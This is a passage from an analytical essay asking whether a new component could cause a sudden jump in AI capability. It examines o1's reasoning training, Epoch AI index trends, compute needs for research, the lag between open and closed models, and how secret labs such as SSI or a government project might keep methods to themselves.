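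Of the four advances, this one looks most like an addition to a finished system, since the training starts from a model that can already write, program and answer questions. OpenAI seems to have worked on it for a year or more. Press reports of an internal project on mathematical reasoning date from November 2023, ten months before o1-preview. During that time the company's released models did not use the method, so the work was isolated from the leading products, though it still had access to a leading developer's models, researchers and chips.

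Scores jumped on some tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, its main model at the time, solved 12% of the problems on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, while o1 solved 74%.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a break across broader measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checking how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures (Epoch's own index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted later results best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. This is the clearest statistical evidence that a new training method caused a jump in several abilities at once.

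The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained them for these conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal an acceleration.

The positive results come mainly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch therefore doubts that the acceleration is as general as its headline figures suggest. It also could not separate the effect of the new training from the effects of other changes in the same months, such as letting models use far more computing power for each answer. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well as the two lines, so it is uncertain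 whether a step occurred.

OpenAI also released the method while it was still improving. On the index, o1-preview scored 135.2 in September and o1 scored 142.3 three months later, a larger gain than o1-preview had brought.

### How large was the o1 jump?

According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024. That is a gain of 4.2 points in a little over 15 months, or about 3.3 points a year. Less than three months later, o1-preview scored 5.2 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

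At the earlier pace, the 5.2-point gain equals about 19 months of progress. Subtracting the time that had passed leaves a jump of about 16 months. At the later pace of 15 points a year, the same gain equals just over four months, and the jump is about one month. Scores on the index shift a little as Epoch adds tests. If o1-preview had scored 135.9, the gain would equal about 21 months of progress at the earlier pace and five at the later one, before subtracting the time that had passed.

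The next table repeats the calculation with other reasonable choices. Eight points a year is Epoch's estimate of the frontier's pace before April 2024. The table includes Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro because its May 2024 score of 132.3 was higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's a month later. The last column treats the whole rise to o1 as one advance.

| Previous best | Pace in points a year | Jump to o1-preview | Jump to o1 |
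|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 (from GPT-4 to Claude) | 16 months | 39 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 (before April 2024) | 5 months | 13 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 (after April 2024) | 1 month | 4 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.5 (from GPT-4 to Gemini) | 3 months | 15 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 (after April 2024) | none | 1 month |

The answer depends on the baseline because the calculation divides the gain by the earlier rate of progress, so the same gain of a few points equals a much longer period of progress when that rate was low.

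Both extremes in the table are unreliable. The pace of 15 points a year comes partly from reasoning models, so using it to judge o1 compares the advance with a trend it helped create. Someone forecasting in the summer of 2024 would not have known that figure. The pace of 3.3 points a year avoids this problem, but it rests on two models and ignores Gemini. It also depends on GPT-4's score, which Epoch puts between 114.6 and 132.7. If GPT-4's true score were 120, the earlier pace would be about 7.9 points a year and the jump to o1-preview would shrink from 16 months to five.

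Epoch dates the change of pace on its index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. The two dates may differ because the measures are noisy, or because other improvements had already sped up progress before OpenAI released o1-preview. Epoch acknowledges that its method for the index looks for a single breakpoint, while real accelerations might be more continuous.

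The largest estimate, 39 months, is about a third of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity. At 3.3 points a year, a ten-year jump would have put the frontier about 33 points above its trend, but the whole rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 was 12 points.

o1 was still important, because the faster progress that followed has mattered more than the initial step. But according to Epoch AI, o1 led the index for only a little over three months, whereas GPT-4 had led for about a year. If jumps in AI come from parts like this, they may put a developer ahead for months and speed up progress over the longer term.

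### Single benchmarks and combined indices

Scores on some individual tests have risen much more steeply. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of how coloured grids change. In May 2025, ARC Prize reported that leading models scored 3.0%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%. Someone who saw only those two results might conclude that developers had added a missing part.

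Steady improvement can produce the same pattern. Epoch's index of mathematics tests assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When θ is far below b, p stays near zero even as the model improves. It then rises quickly as θ passes b and levels off near one. If every question in a test is about equally difficult, the whole test follows this curve.

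The next table compares leading scores that ARC Prize reported between the two ARC-AGI-2 results with the scores expected if ability had risen by the same amount every month.

| Month | Score if ability rose steadily | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| July 2025 | 9% | 16% |
| November 2025 | 49% | 45% |
| December 2025 | 63% | 54% |
| February 2026 | 85% | 85% |

The match is not exact, and the reported scores come from several companies' models, but the table contains no sudden step that needs a special explanation. Over roughly the same period, Epoch's index rose from 146.8 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro in November. This rise of about 7 points in seven months is slightly slower than 15 points a year.

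According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years. Nearly all models often fail a new benchmark at first and the best ones later pass it, so a steep rise in scores is normal. A combined index avoids some of this by overlapping many tests of different difficulty, so that when one reaches its ceiling, harder ones still separate the best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the first version as drawing on nearly 40 tests.

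The combined index is therefore still the better guide to whether a new part has caused a jump towards AGI, but its points may not represent equal gains in capability. The essay *General capability* compares the index's scale to IQ, on which a rise from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. The size of each point depends on the model that Epoch fits to the results, so a straight line on the index does not prove that AI capability is improving at a constant rate.

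A single test would be the right measure if one skill were enough to change everything. The most plausible candidate is AI research, because a sudden gain there could speed up progress in all other skills while barely raising an average across 40 tests. Researchers should then measure the work itself, such as how much faster a laboratory improves its models, rather than performance on puzzles.

According to Globaia's summary, METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026 and estimated that the pace of progress there had about doubled. The assessment relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and METR warned that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Even if the estimate is right, a doubled pace is not in itself a jump, and Globaia does not trace it to one new component.

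## Can a new component be matured without a frontier developer's compute and users?

The teams that developed AlphaGo, the transformer, AlphaFold 2 and o1 all had access to a large company's chips. A group working apart from the leading systems might not have that access. How far it could get depends on how much computing power a component needs before it works well, and on whether anyone can tell this without trying the component in a finished product.

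### From small experiment to frontier model

A new method usually reaches a frontier model in stages. Researchers first compare a small model with and without it. If it helps, they repeat the test at larger sizes, in what developers often call derisking runs. If the gain holds up, they include the method in the large training run that produces the next released model. Developers also spend compute on generating synthetic data and training models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

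Even the results of small tests depend on the rest of the system. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compute individual improvements, such as a better optimiser (the rule for adjusting a network's parameters), save in small models. Multiplying the separate savings suggested that a modern transformer should need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before it. It actually needed 7.9 times less. A team that perfected each part separately and multiplied the savings would have overestimated the total almost threefold.

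A good method can also look bad when the rest of the system doesn't suit it. Researchers long believed that stochastic gradient descent, a simple optimiser, was inferior to the more complex Adam for training transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train larger transformers with stochastic gradient descent, except in small batches, but they cite later work that almost closed the gap with Adam by finding the right settings.

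Larger tests reveal problems that small ones miss. In 2020 researchers published a rule for dividing extra compute between a bigger model and more training text. The rule favoured bigger models, partly because the researchers had worked it out on small ones. A 2022 study found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that both rules work about equally well in the range the 2020 team tested. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for notable models in 2023, the later rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

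Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Running 70,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would have cost about $400 million. A developer is unlikely to risk that much on a method it has not tested itself, so a component from outside would have to go through the earlier stages again, even if its inventors considered it finished.

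### Where frontier developers use their compute

Developers use most of their research and development (R&D) compute for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, plus $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users). Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending in order to go public.

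| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

These are estimates of spending. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of the computing than of the spending. The OpenAI figures come from documents that investors received in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years.

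The balance between research and users has since shifted toward users at OpenAI and toward research at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, whereas R&D took about three quarters of the spending in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the share Anthropic spent on serving paying customers fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% in the first half of 2026. At least 66% of the 2026 total went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The article partly estimated these percentages from Anthropic's October share filing.

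An outside group with MiniMax's budget could spend about $1 on experiments for every $40 OpenAI spent in 2024. Frontier developers can also use their money to test other people's ideas, which makes it harder for a good component to go unused for long.

### How much compute past discoveries took

Many useful methods took little compute to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining methods used in two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the operations used in each original paper's experiments. About half the methods would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with the equivalent of eight H100s. The transformer's own experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 running at full speed could do in about 11 hours.

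A quarter of the methods needed almost no computing operations, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and need only brief tests. Some of those tests still require a lot of hardware. The test of one method for spreading training across many chips used the equivalent of almost 500 H100s.

Barnett found that the compute needed to discover a new method grew about 2.5 times a year, among methods that needed a significant amount. Seven of the eight methods from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² operations, over 1,000 times as many as the transformer. But the most compute-intensive method in Barnett's catalogue took only about 2% as much compute as GPT-4's training. If the trend continues, a typical method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, still far less than a frontier training run took in 2025.

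Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, so his figures leave out failures and early exploration. They also leave out later tests at larger scale, the research each method built on, and methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google kept to themselves. He did not cover training after pretraining. A method that takes little compute to discover can take more to adopt. For example, experiments in the 2022 paper that introduced fill-in-the-middle, which trains models to complete a gap in a text, used about 6.6 × 10²² operations. DeepSeek used another 8.6 × 10²² to check the method in 2024.

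These sums are small for a frontier developer. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at a third of its full speed, an experiment of 10²³ operations costs about $170,000. A thousand of them would cost about $170 million, less than 4% of what OpenAI spent in 2024 on R&D compute other than final training runs. The cost of trying a promising method is probably not what keeps it out of frontier models. Developers may lack the time to try it, or it may look poor in small tests.

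### Methods that look ordinary at small scale

Methods whose advantage grows with scale, such as the transformer, may account for most of the compute that better algorithms have saved. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Using small models, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold saving. To look for the rest, they trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, then measured how performance improved with compute.

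The transformer's advantage was about 8-fold when both kinds of model had to reach an easy target and 29-fold when the target was harder. Extending the curves to 2023 levels of compute gave a 352-fold advantage, even for a transformer trained under the flawed 2020 rule. By contrast, each tweak researchers had made to the transformer since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, usually less than half. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold saving in total. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the transformer and the corrected rule for dividing compute.

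Suppose developers had kept using LSTMs until 2023 and then switched to Transformers. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in Davidson's forecast, the 352-fold reduction in compute would have produced a jump equal to about two and a half years of progress, from a method whose first experiments ran on eight chips. But developers would have had to ignore an 8-fold reduction that was visible in tiny models, and Google's translation team did not ignore it.

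A method that is worse than its rivals in small models but better in large ones would be easier to overlook. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but do not have an example. Such a method could stay out of the leading systems for years, but an outside group could hardly perfect it, because the method would look worse than its rivals in every test the group could afford. If a frontier developer later tried it at full size, the resulting jump would come from scale.

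The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from very small networks. The 352-fold figure extends a curve measured on them, and small errors in its slope would change the result a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues also tested no changes to the training data, and they note that better settings might have made LSTMs more competitive. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had earlier fitted statistical models to published results to look for methods whose advantage grows with scale, and found almost no effect. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is more direct because they trained the competing designs themselves, though only at small sizes.

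*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding and gives an extreme version of it as a formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 leaves C unchanged, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithm. If T is already 1,000, the same increase in A raises C from 100,000 to 1,000,000. Under this formula, a component perfected elsewhere causes a jump only if the developer adopting it has compute to spare.

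The paper also suggests that growing budgets may have led researchers to methods suited to large models. If so, past discoveries don't show what researchers would have found with a small, fixed amount of compute. This is consistent with the estimate in *Foom & Doom 1* that one gaming card could be enough, but it isn't evidence for it.

### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

A group short of chips might compensate by choosing experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. As chips became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, companies used more compute per researcher. The size of that response indicates how easily compute and researchers can replace each other.

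Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute K and research labour L matter equally, research output is

F = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute (K) and labour (L), is above one, extra labour can make up for missing compute. As σ falls towards zero, output approaches the smaller of K and L, so extra labour adds almost nothing when compute is the smaller.

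Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. When they counted total research compute, σ was 2.58. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (A negative value is impossible in their model.)

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58, a group with 1% of a rival's compute could match its research output with about three times as many researchers. If it is zero, no number of researchers would be enough. But the higher estimate cannot hold as compute approaches zero, because it implies that 3.1 times as many researchers could match the rival with no compute.

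The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Their staff numbers include people who do no research, and they estimated many of the salaries. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a later economic model, acknowledges that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back AI progress but leaves the problem to future research.

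For an isolated group, the answer probably depends on the component. If small tests are reliable, good researchers can choose them carefully and waste little compute. If a method's value appears only near frontier scale, the pessimistic estimate fits the group better.

### What users supply

An isolated group might lack users as well as compute. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI cannot become good at most kinds of work without being used for them. His subject is automated AI research inside a data centre, but his argument applies to any developer cut off from customers. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

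Reed claims that AI systems become good at what they can practise. For most jobs, the available text describes the work but does not record somebody doing it. He compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He thinks simulations cannot fill the gap because their designers don't know what customers want, and customers reveal it only by choosing among real products. An isolated developer would therefore improve its test scores without knowing whether its system had become more useful.

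His best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in existing software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepts. Suppose a new method raises a model's score from 60% to 80%. If maintainers would reject half of the accepted solutions both before and after, the real success rate rises from 30% to 40%. If they would reject all the additional solutions, it stays at 30%. A group that never hears from maintainers cannot tell which has happened.

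Several successful methods needed no users, however. AlphaGo improved by playing itself, and reasoning models improved by training on problems whose answers software can check. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that found ways to cut language models' training time by 1%, a reduction engineers can measure directly.

Reed accepts coding as an exception because program text is itself the finished work, unlike a description of a business deal. But a Go program can practise without any written record, which suggests that a reliable check matters more than text. A group could therefore perfect a new training method on checkable problems, and others could apply it wherever somebody finds a way to check results.

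The skills a model learns this way may still be narrow, since the speed-up that followed reasoning models came mainly in mathematics and programming. This supports Reed's view of what such training produces, but it doesn't show that a better learning method would have the same limits.

A method that lets AI keep learning on the job would be the most important test of Reed's argument. Its developers would not need data from every job, because the AI would collect that data after release. Reed replies that they could not tell which of two such methods was better without a varied set of real problems. Unfamiliar games like those in ARC-AGI-3 could supply only part of that variety. The human brain evolved without any practice at running companies, which is a counterexample to the strongest form of his claim. But evolution did test brains in a varied and unforgiving world for a very long time.

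An isolated group can also have its own users. For example, it could sell accountants a small product with a new kind of memory that no frontier model used. Their use of the product would show whether the memory worked in practice, though only for the work they did.

### Which components could mature elsewhere

Taken together, the evidence on compute and users suggests different answers for different components.

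| Component | What an outside group can check | What it would lack | Could it mature in isolation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster way of doing the same calculation | Whether the result is the same and how much time it saves | Large clusters, if the method spreads work over many chips | Usually |
| Small improvement to an existing design | Savings in small models | Knowledge of how it overlaps with the developer's other improvements | Yes, though the gain is small |
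| Architecture whose advantage grows with scale | Part of the advantage | Tests near frontier size | Only partly |
| Method that helps only in very large models | Very little | Almost everything needed to improve it | No, without frontier-scale compute |
| Training method for checkable tasks | Success on those tasks | Evidence that the skills carry over to other work | Largely |
| Skill that only customers can judge | Scores on imperfect tests | Customers' reactions | Only with customers of its own |

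The components that are easiest to mature outside a frontier developer tend to bring the smallest gains. Gundlach and colleagues found that most improvements to the transformer each cut the compute needed by less than half. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, even halving the compute needed is worth less than four months of progress. An architecture like the transformer can be worth years of progress, but its inventors would need large models to refine it fully.

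A wealthy outsider could avoid this limit. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute is probably outside the leading developers, so some companies or governments could run large tests of their own. A group without such resources would need a method that it can perfect on checkable problems that take little compute, and that then works on nearly everything else. Byrnes expects such a method to exist, but none of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue fits that description.

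## Can a developer keep a component to itself long enough?

A frontier developer has the large models and the customers that most outside groups lack, so it could perfect a component in secret as a side project. Whether this leads to a jump depends on how long the developer can keep the component to itself. If rivals discover it or hear about it early, they will put a crude version into their own systems, and progress will be gradual.

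### Jumps in public and jumps inside a laboratory

Outsiders judge a developer by what it releases, so they can see a jump where its staff saw steady progress. Suppose a new training method lets a developer's best internal model gain 28 points a year on Epoch AI's index, twice the public trend of 14, at a steady rate of a little over two points a month. Outsiders would see progress speed up if the developer released a model every month, but they would see a single 28-point gain if it released nothing for a year. That gain would be 14 points above the trend, so the jump would equal one extra year of normal progress.

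Secrecy alone does not produce a jump. If the internal model had kept improving at the old pace of 14 points a year, its score when released after a year of secrecy would have matched the trend.

A developer can have a model for months before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. The model then led the index for another year.

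In this example the best existing system already uses the new method, and nobody has developed anything in isolation. In isolated development, the company's main models would keep using the workaround while a side project improved the replacement. The jump would then surprise most of the company's researchers too.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, assumes that a jump to AGI would leave one project in the lead at first, because one would presumably get there before the others. Without a jump, high fixed costs could still limit the field to a few projects. The paper predicts that abilities will spread more widely if AIs can easily exchange what they have learned, including small changes to their code.

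Outsiders may get a better view of progress inside laboratories. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time and had asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A sudden fall would reveal a jump inside the company even if no product had changed. But the measure covers only pretraining, so it would miss components added later, such as the reinforcement learning behind o1.

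### How fast rivals catch up

The reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models is the best-documented case of a method spreading. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without publishing the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Google had its own reasoning model available by December. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 and published its training method, which was to reward a model, on a large scale, for correct answers to problems that software can check. An experimental version learned to reason through this training without first studying worked examples.

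R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on the WeirdML tasks, calls it the first really capable open reasoning model, although it did not catch up with the best closed models.

OpenAI's advantage lasted longer than those four months, since the press had reported on its reasoning project about 14 months before R1. For the first ten of those months, rivals did not know whether the approach would work. They learned that it did when OpenAI released o1-preview, although the company kept the details secret.

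Most other evidence compares whole models rather than single methods. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 how far the best open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed ones since January. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured the lag as the time since any closed model first reached the open model's score on the Artificial Analysis index.

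| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B behind GPT-4 | More than a year | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* |
| DeepSeek-R1 behind o1-preview, as a reasoning model | Four months | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* |
| Open models behind closed ones since January 2026 | Four months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 behind GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
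| Open models behind closed ones on furniture assembly | About seven months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | Seven months on average, from four to 14 | Epoch AI |

The four-month average may be too low. Edwards and Emberson also put the gap at 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. They compare it with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The estimate also depends on the index. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, is 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. On Epoch AI's index it scored 152.7, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier.

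The lag of open and Chinese developers behind the American leaders does not measure how quickly a method spreads. Part of the lag exists because these developers often have fewer chips. A rival can also match a score without the leader's component by using a larger model or better data. A developer could keep a component secret for years, but the component is not worth years of progress if rivals keep up without it.

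The best closed models overtake one another even faster. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on Epoch AI's index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the start of July 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about 2 points.

However, the count is of models, so one company can overtake itself. On the scores that Epoch AI published in July 2026, OpenAI's models appear to have held first place from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 until at least the start of July, while the leading model changed several times. But OpenAI's larger leads did not last. In April, its GPT-5.5 Pro was 5 points, or about four months of progress, ahead of the best model from any other company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored within 0.3 points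 of GPT-5.5 Pro. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's latest Fable model on the index, according to Zvi in *AI #195*.

### How methods get out

Components spread most directly through publication. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and any developer could adopt it the same week. All 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue, which covers two openly released models, came from published papers.

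People also carry methods between companies. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* describes a growing number of researchers who leave large companies to found laboratories. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab. Researchers who leave cannot legally take code, but they remember which approaches worked and which failed, so their new employer can skip many experiments.

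Rivals can also learn from a model's answers. Training one model on the output of another is called distillation, and developers often forbid customers to do it. In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #193* described "massive fraudulent distillation", with OpenAI's Astra as the new favourite target. Distillation copies some of the skills that a component produced, but not the component itself. For example, if a company released a model that keeps learning after training, a rival could train on a million of its answers and get a model that knew some of the same things but still couldn't learn after training.

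Several teams can also find the same thing independently, especially when its ingredients are public, as o1's were. In November 2026, more than one company made progress in mathematics. Zvi reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had cited in 2025 as a problem that had defeated many people. Google then began producing proofs as well. Outsiders can't tell whether the two companies used similar methods.

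Until a developer publishes its work or releases a model that can be distilled, other developers can obtain a component only through people who know about it, by theft, or by discovering it themselves. The months before a release are therefore the best opportunity to develop a component in isolation.

### Which developers are keeping things back

Frontier developers publish less than they used to. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training method, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying important papers on generative AI by six months. Epoch AI's July table gives an estimate of training compute for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

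Developers also have models that the public can't use. For example, Epoch AI listed Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased. This is weak evidence for isolated development, because the system's existence was public and a withheld model can use the same methods as released ones. But a developer that withholds its best model can have a more capable model than any on sale.

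The new laboratories are more likely to develop a component in isolation. According to Singh, The Economist counted 29 of them founded over two years, which had raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published any code, often as a demonstration. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, a Russian report of July 2026, reports that these companies are betting on approaches they think the large developers missed.

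SSI comes closest to the missing-gear account. Its website says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", so it originally planned to sell nothing before building one. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that SSI published no research in its first two years and that for most of that time its website held little more than a mission statement and job openings. Sutskever said in a statement quoted by The Insider that SSI's work focuses on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works, which is also where Byrnes expects the decisive algorithm to come from.

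SSI is also large enough for Byrnes's scenario. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026 that the company had hired more than 50 people. At that size, it could do 30 person-years of research, Byrnes's upper limit, in about seven months.

SSI has not kept entirely to its plan, however. In July 2026 Nvidia invested in it and promised enough hardware to raise its computing power tenfold. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reported that Nvidia agreed only after getting "rare access" to SSI's secret research, and that Sutskever said the company had research that deserved to be scaled up. Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, then said the company would release its first model in August. Globes reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. SSI does not seem to have released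 a model by early December.

Outsiders do not know what SSI has built. Globes cited experts who believed that its model could update its own parameters while reading a document, whereas current models hold new information only temporarily. 凤凰网 quoted a commentator who relayed what they called an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. If the rumours are right, SSI has the kind of component that Yudkowsky and Soares thought might make something "click". The rumours may equally be marketing, since several of the people hinting at a breakthrough had money in the company.

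SSI's research, whatever it contains, became harder to keep secret as the company grew, because SSI needed more chips to scale up and its chip supplier looked at the research before investing. This fits Christiano's expectation that a company with something valuable will want to use or sell an early version. But SSI also shows that investors will fund two years of silence, which supports Yudkowsky's belief that a small team can work on a neglected path for a long time.

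A company like SSI still needs a mature system to which it can add its component. Open-weight models make this easier, because a laboratory that has perfected a memory component or a training method can apply it to a downloaded model and start only about four to seven months behind the frontier. If the component were worth three years of progress, that gap would hardly matter. A new architecture would be harder to use this way, because the laboratory would have to repeat the pretraining.

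### A secret government project

A government could hide a project more thoroughly than a company can. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the United States would take over AGI development within a few years. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. But Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that such a project would be hard to hide and would invite rivals to sabotage it.

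The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project treats a state effort that gathers most of the world's researchers as a separate way for one project to end up alone in the lead. Such an effort would not need a jump in capability, because a project with the best staff and the most chips would be the frontier. Its models could improve gradually in secret, and when the government revealed one, the public would see several years of progress at once.

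The original Manhattan Project kept its work from the public for about three years, but not from the Soviet Union, which became the main American rival. Soviet spies sent out details of the bomb before the first American test in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. An AI project would have to protect model parameters that fit on a few disks. A stolen bomb design still required years of work to produce plutonium, but a thief with the parameters would need only enough chips to run the model.

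A state project that isolated its researchers to keep its work secret would hear less about public discoveries and have few ordinary users to find faults in its models. It would probably need to take over a frontier developer to start with a mature system, and the public would notice if a leading company suddenly stopped releasing models.

### How large a jump months of secrecy would allow

The toy model shows how long a component has to stay out of the leading systems to cause a large jump. Suppose it starts out as good as the workaround, which doubles in quality once a year. If the component doubles g times a year and stays out of leading systems for T years, it ends up 2^((g − 1)T) times as good as the workaround. As long as the rest of the system is good enough to use all of that quality, the jump in years is

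J = (g − 1) × T

The next table gives the jump for several values. Ten months is the time from the first press reports of OpenAI's reasoning project to the release of o1-preview.

| Time outside the leading systems | Component doubles every six months | Every three months | Every five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 7 weeks | 5 months | 14 months |
| Four months | 4 months | 1 year | 3 years |
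| Ten months | 10 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Two years | 2 years | 6 years | 18 years |
| Five years | 5 years | 15 years | 45 years |

If a component improved as fast as artificial light did after the laser, doubling about every six months, keeping it out of the leading systems for ten months would produce a ten-month jump. That is within the range estimated for o1-preview, which runs from zero to 16 months depending on the baseline, although the agreement may be a coincidence.

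A ten-year jump would be much harder. A component that doubled every six months would have to stay out of the leading systems for ten years, and no AI developer has kept anything important secret for that long. If the component stayed out for only ten months, it would have to double about every four weeks. Ordinary engineering rarely improves a component that fast, but a developer might manage it with a crude component by suddenly giving it far more compute.

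A few months of secrecy could be enough in Byrnes's scenario, which takes two years at most. But the developer of a component that needs five years of improvement would have to keep its staff, satisfy its investors and hope that nobody else had the same idea, while rivals with far more compute searched the same field. A published component that everybody ignored would be more likely than a secret one to stay out of the leading systems for five years, because there would be no secret to leak.

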